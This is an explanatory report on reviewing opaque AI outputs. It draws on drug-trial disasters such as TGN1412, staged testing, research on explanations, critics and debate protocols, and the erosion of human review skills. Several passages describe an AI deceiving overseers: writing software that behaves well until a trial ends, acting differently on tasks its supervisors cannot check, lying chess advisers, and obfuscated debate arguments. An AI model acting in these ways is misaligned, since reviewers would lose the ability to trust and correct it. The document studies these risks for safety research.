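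### Proteins that bind their targets

A protein in the body can behave unexpectedly in many more ways. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five human proteins. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, explains that GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes. A specialist model then chose the amino acids, the units that make up a protein chain, and two other specialist models filtered out weak candidates. The company Onava made and tested the remaining 322 proteins. Of these, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including 18 that bound to one target and only one that bound to another.

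凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model. The comparison is loose because some of the targets differed. A study that Anthropic published in August had a higher rate than either. Claude chose and ran existing specialist programs, and tests by two outside laboratories showed that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, according to Vonk's *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (2026).

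GPT-6.2's designs could come with some rationale. 凤凰网 reports that for the target IL-7Rα, the model first suggested how a designed protein might interact with the target, then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. Only three of the designs bound to IL-7Rα. A chemist who approved designs because their rationale sounded plausible would probably have approved many that failed.

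Chemists can tolerate such a high failure rate because a protein that fails to bind in a laboratory dish costs little money and hurts nobody. They can make hundreds and keep the few that work. Injecting all 322 into people to see which ones helped would be unacceptable, so a designed protein has to go through a series of tests before anyone uses it as a drug.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
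|---|---|---|
| Predicted structure | The protein should fold into the intended shape and fit its target | Whether the real protein does so |
| Binding | The protein attaches to its target, and how tightly | What the attachment does, and what else the protein attaches to |
| Cell tests | Cells respond as intended, and the types tested survive | Effects that involve other cells, whole organs or more time |
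| Animal tests | Animals of that species tolerate the doses tested | Whether people differ in a way that matters |
| Human trials | The participants tolerate the drug and, in later trials, benefit from it | Rare or late harm, and harm to people unlike the participants |

The OpenAI results show that a predicted structure can be weak evidence. All 322 proteins had passed the computer filters, yet 287 did not detectably bind. Design and prediction programs may also share errors because they learn from many of the same public structures.

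Binding is stronger evidence because it is measured on the real protein. But as Faisal points out, OpenAI published no data on how tightly the proteins bind, how strong their effects are or whether they are toxic. A protein that attaches to a receptor might block it, activate it or do nothing. It might also attach to some of the many thousands of other kinds of protein in human cells. Binding is therefore good evidence that a protein can do the first part of its task, but little evidence about whether it causes harm elsewhere in the body.

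### TGN1412

A drug can also bind to exactly the right target and nearly kill everyone who takes it. In the early 2000s, the German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody (a protein that attaches to a specific molecule). People designed it and had a rationale for it. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and could activate these cells without the signal they normally also need from another receptor. In animals, this mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. TeGenero hoped to use it against autoimmune diseases and a type of leukaemia.

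*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the drug did well in each test. It bound strongly to human CD28 but not to two closely related receptors. In the laboratory, it made human T cells multiply, as intended, without a dangerous inflammatory reaction. Monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. Levels of some cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other, rose moderately in the treated monkeys, but they showed no sign of illness.

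On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, at a private unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two received salt water. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the dose monkeys had tolerated. Staff started the infusions ten minutes apart. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the men given the drug developed severe headaches and back pain after about an hour, and that their blood pressure fell a few hours later. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys.

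Their immune systems had released a flood of cytokines, called a cytokine storm. The typical count of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, fell by 97% within eight hours. An outside laboratory analysed the blood samples, and staff did not have the results while the men were getting worse. All six survived, two after prolonged intensive care, and the Royal Statistical Society (2007) notes that some suffered long-term consequences.

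Investigators found no contamination or dosing error. A government-appointed expert group concluded that the reaction was an "on-target" effect, as Science Business reported in *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. The drug harmed the men by activating CD28, as it was designed to do, so a more accurate binding test would only have confirmed that it bound well.

### Why the earlier tests missed the danger

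The results of the cell tests depended on a detail of the method. After the disaster, government scientists added TGN1412 to human blood and still saw no cytokine storm, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007). Later that year, *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007) reported that human white blood cells released large amounts of cytokines if the antibody was fixed to a surface instead of floating freely. A reviewer in 2006 could have understood the original cell results and still been falsely reassured.

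The monkey results took longer to explain. One early theory was that CD28 differed by up to 4% between monkeys and people, so the drug bound less strongly in monkeys. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* refuted this by sequencing the CD28 gene in 25 monkeys and finding that the part outside the cell, where TGN1412 attaches, was identical to the human version. The drug bound equally well to both species' T cells, but the monkey cells didn't show the rise in calcium that indicates activation.

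*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* dates a probable explanation to 2010. Human effector memory T cells carry CD28 and can release cytokines quickly. The equivalent cells in these monkeys lack CD28, so TGN1412 could not activate them. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* says that nobody knew of this difference in 2006. The difference may not be the full explanation, since *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers also underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which attaches to receptors on other cells.

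TeGenero had reason to trust the monkey tests because its drug, TGN1412, bound to the same receptor in monkeys and humans. That was true, but it wasn't enough to justify relying on the tests. Reviewers could have understood the company's rationale perfectly and still approved the trial, because nobody's rationale included the missing fact. The same was true of the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, though TGN1412's harm appeared within hours.

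### How first trials changed

The expert group, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, made 22 recommendations, which *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) describes as major changes to drug testing. One was to give the first dose of a high-risk drug to one person and wait for any reaction before dosing anyone else (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*).

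Some arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. If staff give a new person a first dose at regular intervals of s, and harm takes a time d to appear, then the number of people dosed by the time anyone sees harm is about

1 + d/s.

With infusions every ten minutes and first symptoms after about an hour, seven people would have been infused by the time symptoms appeared. Attarwala reports that the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when the last received the drug. With a 24-hour gap, only one man would have been infused, even if the staff had ignored the headaches and stopped only when he became critically ill.

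The group also recommended a different way to choose the first dose. TeGenero had followed the usual method, which starts from the highest dose that does no visible harm to animals, adjusts it for body size and divides by a safety factor. The alternative is to start from the smallest dose that should have any effect in people, known as the minimal anticipated biological effect level. For a drug that acts by attaching to a receptor, researchers can estimate the share of receptors it will occupy as

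C/(C + K),

where C is the drug's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. For TGN1412, K was about 1.9 nanomolar. A dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram gives a 70-kilogram man 7 milligrams, which in 2.5 litres of blood plasma comes to about 19 nanomolar. The share is therefore 19/(19 + 1.9), or about 91%.

The dose was 500 times below the safe level in monkeys, but it was enough to occupy nearly all the receptors. A dose about 90 times smaller would have occupied only 10% of them. The calculation shows that the men were about to experience almost the full effect of the drug. It doesn't predict what that effect would be, or that it would include a cytokine storm.

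Researchers later resumed trials of the same antibody, renamed TAB08. They started at a thousandth of the London dose and saw no cytokine storm. The small doses helped partly because the researchers knew which receptor the drug acted on and how strongly it bound. Testing in stages can replace some understanding, but it works better if the people planning the stages know something about the mechanism.

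### Approving drugs without knowing how they work

Drug regulators don't require a complete explanation of how a drug works. American law, for example, requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, and many approved drugs have labels that list their mechanism as unknown. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness. They have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since 1949, and researchers have several theories about why it helps.

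Lithium is an example of how measurement can substitute for explanation. Doctors can't fully explain its benefit, but they know from experience which harms to look for. A harmful dose is not much larger than an effective one, so they measure the amount in a patient's blood and adjust the dose. They also check the kidneys and thyroid, which lithium can damage.

Nobody has such experience with a new drug, so researchers acquire it in stages. A phase 1 trial usually involves a few dozen people and begins with a small dose, which the researchers raise if nobody has a serious reaction. Phase 2 tests the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 often involves thousands and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers write stopping rules into the protocol in advance, such as giving no more doses if one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug probably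 caused. Random assignment lets them attribute an improvement to the drug without knowing how the drug produced it.

Monitoring continues after approval, because even large trials can miss harm that is rare or slow. Millions of people took the painkiller rofecoxib during its more than five years on the market. Merck withdrew it in 2004, when a long trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

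These methods are mostly outcome-only review, but they limit how much damage each trial can do before anyone looks at the result. Reviewers of opaque AI outputs can do something similar. The shop with the 400,000-line payment system could use it at one till for a month, with a limit on each payment, before installing it everywhere. If it charged the first ten customers twice, the shop could refund them and switch it off.

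### Where staged exposure fails

Staging works well when harm appears soon, affects only those exposed and ends when exposure ends. The TGN1412 trial met all three conditions reasonably well, and longer gaps between participants' doses could have limited the harm to one person. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, met only the second condition.

Attarwala reports that animals tolerated fialuridine at a hundred times the human dose, and that a pilot study of 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks at first found no sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure, and the researchers stopped the drug for everyone. Seven patients still developed severe liver damage. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants. The drug had apparently become part of the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that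 supply cells with energy, so the damage built up slowly and continued after the last dose.

If a drug takes thirteen weeks to cause visible harm and a trial gives it to one new patient a week, fourteen people will have received it by the time the first falls ill. The researchers would have reason to wait thirteen weeks between patients only if they already suspected such a delay. They could easily choose too short a wait. In later tests on woodchucks infected with hepatitis B, the drug reduced the virus without apparent harm for the first eight weeks, and the animals did not begin to lose weight until the twelfth.

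Stopping rules also depend on people applying them promptly. A French trial of a drug called BIA 10-2474 proceeded in stages, and dozens of people had taken single or smaller doses without serious harm. In January 2016, a volunteer went to hospital on his fifth day of repeated doses. Despite this warning, staff gave the drug to the other volunteers in his group the next morning. He died a week after going to hospital, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

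Testing on a small scale limits the harm from a drug, which stays in the people who take it, but not from something that keeps spreading. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He released it on only one computer, but he had misjudged how fast it would spread, and within about a day it had disabled thousands of machines, a substantial fraction of the internet at the time. If something doubles every week and its harm takes thirteen weeks to appear, one copy will have become 8,192 (2¹³) before anyone sees a problem. The same applies to a designed organism that can reproduce, and to dangerous information once someone has published it.

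Other harms appear only at scale, so a small first stage won't reveal them. A trial of a few hundred refrigerators would never have shown that their gases damaged the ozone layer, because the effect was noticeable only with emissions from many millions of refrigerators. A trading program might likewise be harmless when one bank uses it but destabilise a market when every bank does.

Software, unlike a molecule, can also behave differently depending on the circumstances of the test. TGN1412 had the same chemical properties in a trial as it would have had in a pharmacy, but a program can change its behavior after reading the date, counting its users or checking whether it has access to real accounts. This could be accidental, as with an error that occurs only above a million customers. An AI system trying to deceive its reviewers could also write the program to behave well until the trial was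 over. Adding more stages would help only if one of them included the condition that triggered the harm.

Some plans can't be tried on a small scale first. Yudkowsky's pivotal acts are an extreme case, since stopping a thousandth of the world's dangerous AI projects would teach reviewers little about what would happen if all of them were stopped. Reviewers could still test parts of such a plan separately, but those tests wouldn't show how the parts would work together or how other people would react.

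Where staging is unreliable, people can sometimes make the harm reversible instead. If the shop keeps copies of its records where the payment system has no permission to alter them, the shop can recover from an erasure that nobody predicted, even one that happens a year after the trial ended. The shop would need to check from time to time that it could restore the records. But a backup would not help if the system sent customers' card details to a thief, because the thief would still have them after the shop restored its records.

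## Explanations and AI assistance for reviewers

When a trial would be too dangerous or too slow, a reviewer has to judge the output before it is used and may ask an AI system for help. The system could explain the output, split it into parts that are easier to check, point out faults or argue about it with another AI system. Such help sometimes improves the reviewer's judgement, but sometimes it is worse than no help because it only makes the reviewer more confident.

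### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust an AI system in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so nobody could do best by always following or always ignoring it. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89% right. Adding an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, didn't help (88%).

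The explanations did, however, make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so accuracy tended to rise when the AI was right and fall when it was wrong. Highlights chosen by an expert did no better. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations there improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and may have learned from them to rely on the AI less.

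The gains and losses roughly cancelled because the study counted every mistake equally. They would not cancel for someone screening outputs for danger, since accepting a dangerous output does far more harm than rejecting a safe one.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. If an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze and draws the path, anyone can trace the path to see whether it reaches the exit. A list of the features that most influenced the AI might be accurate but wouldn't help anyone check the answer. The path is a certificate for a "yes" answer, like a finished exam timetable.

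Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The real pattern is probably less clear-cut, because Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the explanations, and Bansal and colleagues had listed one of the five successes, a quiz study, among those where the AI did better by itself.

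### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a form of help that avoided most of this problem, at least for a while. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and people averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

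Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences, each with a separate group. Individuals without help averaged 69.3%. Search results and quotations from web pages, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised the average to 73.3%, and no other kind of help clearly improved it. People given this help did better than unaided people when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored about 85% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

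In a later round, people's unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, now made them less accurate than when they worked alone. An assistant that passed a test with inexperienced reviewers may therefore need retesting a few months later.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that providing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Explanations can also cover the AI's doubts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares ordinary explanations, which connect the evidence to the verdict, with explanations that connect the evidence to the model's uncertainty.

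### Measuring help without superhuman tasks

To measure whether AI assistance helps reviewers, researchers need to know the right answers, which is difficult for outputs that nobody understands. They can instead test people who know less than the AI on tasks where experts know more and can mark the answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed this method, called sandwiching, in 2021. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could question an unreliable chatbot answered more questions correctly than either the chatbot or people without it. Other researchers create the knowledge gap artificially, for instance by letting the AI read a text that they hide from the judge.

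Sandwiching works only where trustworthy experts exist. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, recommends a randomised trial with planted errors, which needs no expert to solve the task:

1. Take a real request and an AI system's answer to it.
2. Make a copy of the answer and introduce a subtle flaw.
3. Show each reviewer either the original or the flawed copy, chosen at random, and give only some reviewers the assistance.
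4. Compare how often the two groups find the flaw.

The originals matter because an assistant can help reviewers catch more flaws just by making them more suspicious of every answer. Suppose reviewers reject 40% of flawed answers and 5% of sound ones on their own, but 70% and 50% with an assistant. They catch many more flaws with the assistant, but it hardly changes the odds that an approved answer is flawed. Review multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, without the assistant and by 0.3/0.5, or 0.60, with it.

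Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. People tend to plant flaws that are too easy to find, so Leike would have AI systems write them. But then the assistant might recognise another AI's tampering without understanding what is wrong with the answer. And nobody can plant a kind of flaw they haven't thought of.

The same technique can show how people use an assistant that gives wrong answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked on three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those whose work included the most misinformation kept going back to the chatbot's answers throughout the task.

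### Splitting an output into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a whole output may be able to judge one part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI goes through the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second objects that the live system runs a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up which version is installed.

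Some tasks don't split into parts that are easy to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a new AI system is scheming. One part of that task might be deciding how much an experiment on a different model matters, and experts could disagree about that too. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is unclear how often this is true in safety research. Mistakes in different parts may also have the same cause, such as a faulty measurement that several parts rely on.

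Someone also has to check that the conclusion follows from the parts. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a dishonest debater could make a series of true statements that together gave a false impression. They changed the rules so that the opponent could challenge the step from the statements to the conclusion.

### Critiques

An AI critic looks for faults and leaves the reviewer to confirm them. In an OpenAI study that Leike describes, people found more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques, whether an AI or a person had written the summary. In 2024 OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

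*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when critiques are likely to help, though its judges were AI models. Weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the verdicts and cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often repeated the critic's objections without checking them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits Fok and Weld's argument that assistance works by helping people check answers.

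Leike hopes to use critics in stages. People would train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, use it to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. It is hard to know when to stop trusting the assistant, because it might recognise that a task is beyond what its supervisors can check and behave differently on it.

### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which two AI systems defend different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In theory, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE this way, but only if the debaters had unlimited computing power.

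Early experiments with human judges were encouraging when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges of AI debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people with neither the story nor a debate. Some of this improvement came from debaters quoting the story, which is less relevant to a reviewer who can see the whole output but doesn't understand it.

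In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on scientific and technological topics they were unlikely to know, such as supersonic aviation. They arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants answered a two-choice question, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer.

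| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The judges started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would also have raised their score. The percentages imply 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 57.6% right about 9% of the time. Even judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were wrong a quarter of the time. Voting looks more promising, although Carro and colleagues calculated those results afterwards from individual answers. Letting the judges discuss the question brought no further improvement.

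Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate on their human fact-checkers, showing them full AI arguments for both verdicts. The debate neither helped nor misled the fact-checkers, perhaps because they ignored it.

### Deception chess

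Two informal chess games tested whether a weak player can use expert advice when some of the experts are lying. The player had three advisers while playing against a chess program, one honest and two secretly trying to make the player lose. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in 2023, which the player won. Afterwards, the player thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray the player later, but never had the chance because the program played so badly.

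The same liar once invented a danger to the queen to talk the player out of the move all three advisers thought was best. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had prevented a serious mistake. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a good sacrifice, but everyone else distrusted it because it looked like a trap.

In the second game, a beginner with stronger advisers lost. Short of time, the beginner captured a rook on a dishonest adviser's suggestion, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder, and lost the queen. The beginner was already sure that the adviser who suggested the capture was lying, and correctly guessed the other liar once told there were two. The player in the first game had won without knowing whom to trust. Two games can't establish much, but these suggest that spotting a liar and judging a particular piece of advice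 are different skills. The wider gap in ability in the second game also made it harder for the honest adviser to explain why a move was bad.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics questions. They found ways to deal with evasive answers and shifting definitions, but not with what they call obfuscated arguments. In these, a debater defends a false claim with an argument so long that neither side can find the mistake, though both know there is one.

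For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test can show that it is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no actual factor. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false, but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one divides the chosen range into ten again. If one assertion in ten is false each time, the chance of guessing correctly three times in a row is one in a thousand.

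The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In both cases, one debater says a mistake is unlikely, the other says there must be one somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to hold up despite several. They think many important decisions aren't supported by such an argument, since experts often rely on experience they can't break down into steps a layperson could check.

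### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI system is the "prover" and the other the "estimator":

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be true.
2. The prover splits the answer into a few subclaims that are supposed to support it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
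4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors and loses points for predicting wrongly. It also gets a starting reward if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's.

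Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify which. The estimator can assign each a 10% chance of being the only false one. The prover can't exploit this, because it can't tell which probabilities are too high and which are too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can always find probabilities that the prover can't reliably fault. An honest prover can still secure a minimum score, so a prover scores higher by telling the truth.

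This guarantee for honest provers requires a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε,

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives ρ = 4. If an argument fails whenever any one of its ten steps fails, ρ = 10. The honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. At a depth of three, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the other. The smaller this score is, the more accurate the estimator has to be, and the more computing power it needs. That power may also grow very quickly with the number of subclaims, since the published bound includes a factor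 that passes a billion at ten.

The protocol therefore rejects long, fragile arguments, including sound ones. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes objected that the protocol does not solve the original physics examples, and that the difficulty had always been to tell sound fragile arguments from obfuscated ones. Irving agreed that the protocol doesn't settle how serious obfuscation is in practice. Rejecting both is the right kind of error for a reviewer worried about catastrophe, but a large program is often correct only if thousands of details are correct, so the protocol may reject sound arguments for such programs.

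The result also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim in its honest argument. The estimator must have roughly the same knowledge as the prover, so Irving would use the same or a similar model for both. People must judge the final claims correctly, and Irving accepts that a systematic human bias could break the method. Training must reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, and the exceptions could include the most important one. (The first version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.) *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes its case only for low-stakes settings, and it lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things still needed.

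### What a reviewer knows after getting help

As with security flaws in software, a reviewer can confirm a fault that a critic reports, but learns much less when the critic finds nothing. Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful, and the critic finds the fault in 80% of those and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the output is harmful falls to about 0.4%. But if 2% of outputs have a fault that would cause a catastrophe, and the critic finds only 10% of those faults, an output in which it finds nothing still has about a 1.8% chance of containing one.

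A debate also leaves most of the output unexamined. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the person who looked up the library version knows which AI was right about it, but still doesn't know why the rest of the program works. Their confidence in the rest depends on assuming that the second AI would have raised any more serious problem.

That assumption fails if both systems make the same mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which a judge nearly always accepts an answer on which two AI advisers agree. If each adviser is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong answer 1% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they will agree on a wrong answer 10% of the time. Arguing also can't bring out a fact that neither system knows, such as the difference between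 human and monkey immune cells that nobody knew about in 2006.

Using different models as judges may help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied AI judges from 58% to 64%, but didn't help panels made up of copies of one model. In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

Reviewers can also measure how often two systems make the same errors by giving both the same planted faults. If each system misses 20% of the faults and their errors are independent, the second will catch 80% of the faults that the first misses, but if both miss the same 15% of all the faults, the second will catch only 25% of those the first misses.

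## How review shifts from reasons to outcomes

Critiques and debates help only reviewers who are still trying to follow an output's rationale. An organisation can drift away from this kind of review without anyone deciding that it should. At first, staff approve outputs because they can see why they should work. Later, they approve them because the tests pass and the last thousand outputs caused no trouble, which is outcome-only review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, bring together evidence on this drift and argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

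### More output and a better record

The shift can start when there is too much to review. By mid-2026, reviewers of open-source AI projects were writing less than half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems write code that experts couldn't understand. They cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task after a general request, while a person supervised it, corrected its course and approved the result. A person can do this without understanding the result. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

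A good record then makes careful reading look wasteful. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each change and one change in 500 has a fault. Even a reviewer who never misses a fault has to read for about 167 hours to find one. If a better model makes one fault in 5,000 changes, finding it takes about 1,667 hours. A manager could reasonably stop paying for this review if a typical fault takes a day to repair, but one of the remaining faults might erase every customer's records.

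Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described steps by which organisations adopt AI. He says Anthropic has reached the step where development runs automatically and people manage only the exceptions. This approach works for problems that show up as exceptions.

### Deferring to the system

People who oversee a system that is usually right tend to accept its suggestions and overlook problems it misses, even when they have the information to catch the errors. Psychologists call this automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made these errors about 55% of the time, although they could have checked the relevant information.

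That figure comes with no comparison to pilots who lacked the automated aid. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made such a comparison in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that the aid would have missed. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59%, although they had the same instruments.

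Experienced programmers take similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Deferring to an AI system can be sensible. If the system is right 99% of the time and its reviewer 90%, a reviewer who overruled it at every disagreement would usually be wrong. But if the reviewer always defers, the organisation is relying entirely on the system's record, even if the organisation describes the reviewer as a safeguard in its procedures.

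### Losing the ability to judge

Reviewers who defer for long enough may lose the ability to judge plans for themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial operators who had become supervisors of automatic controls. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then expect people to take over when the automation fails. By then the operators are out of practice, and the situation is probably unusual. Bainbridge noted that supervisors at the time relied on skills they had gained by doing the work manually, which later generations would lack. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a person can't be expected to tell which of its decisions to accept.

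Software review may now be at the stage Bainbridge described, since many people who approve AI-written code learned to program without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens to people who learn with it. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

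Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to it. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more about errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them.

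Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check the code or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
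| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
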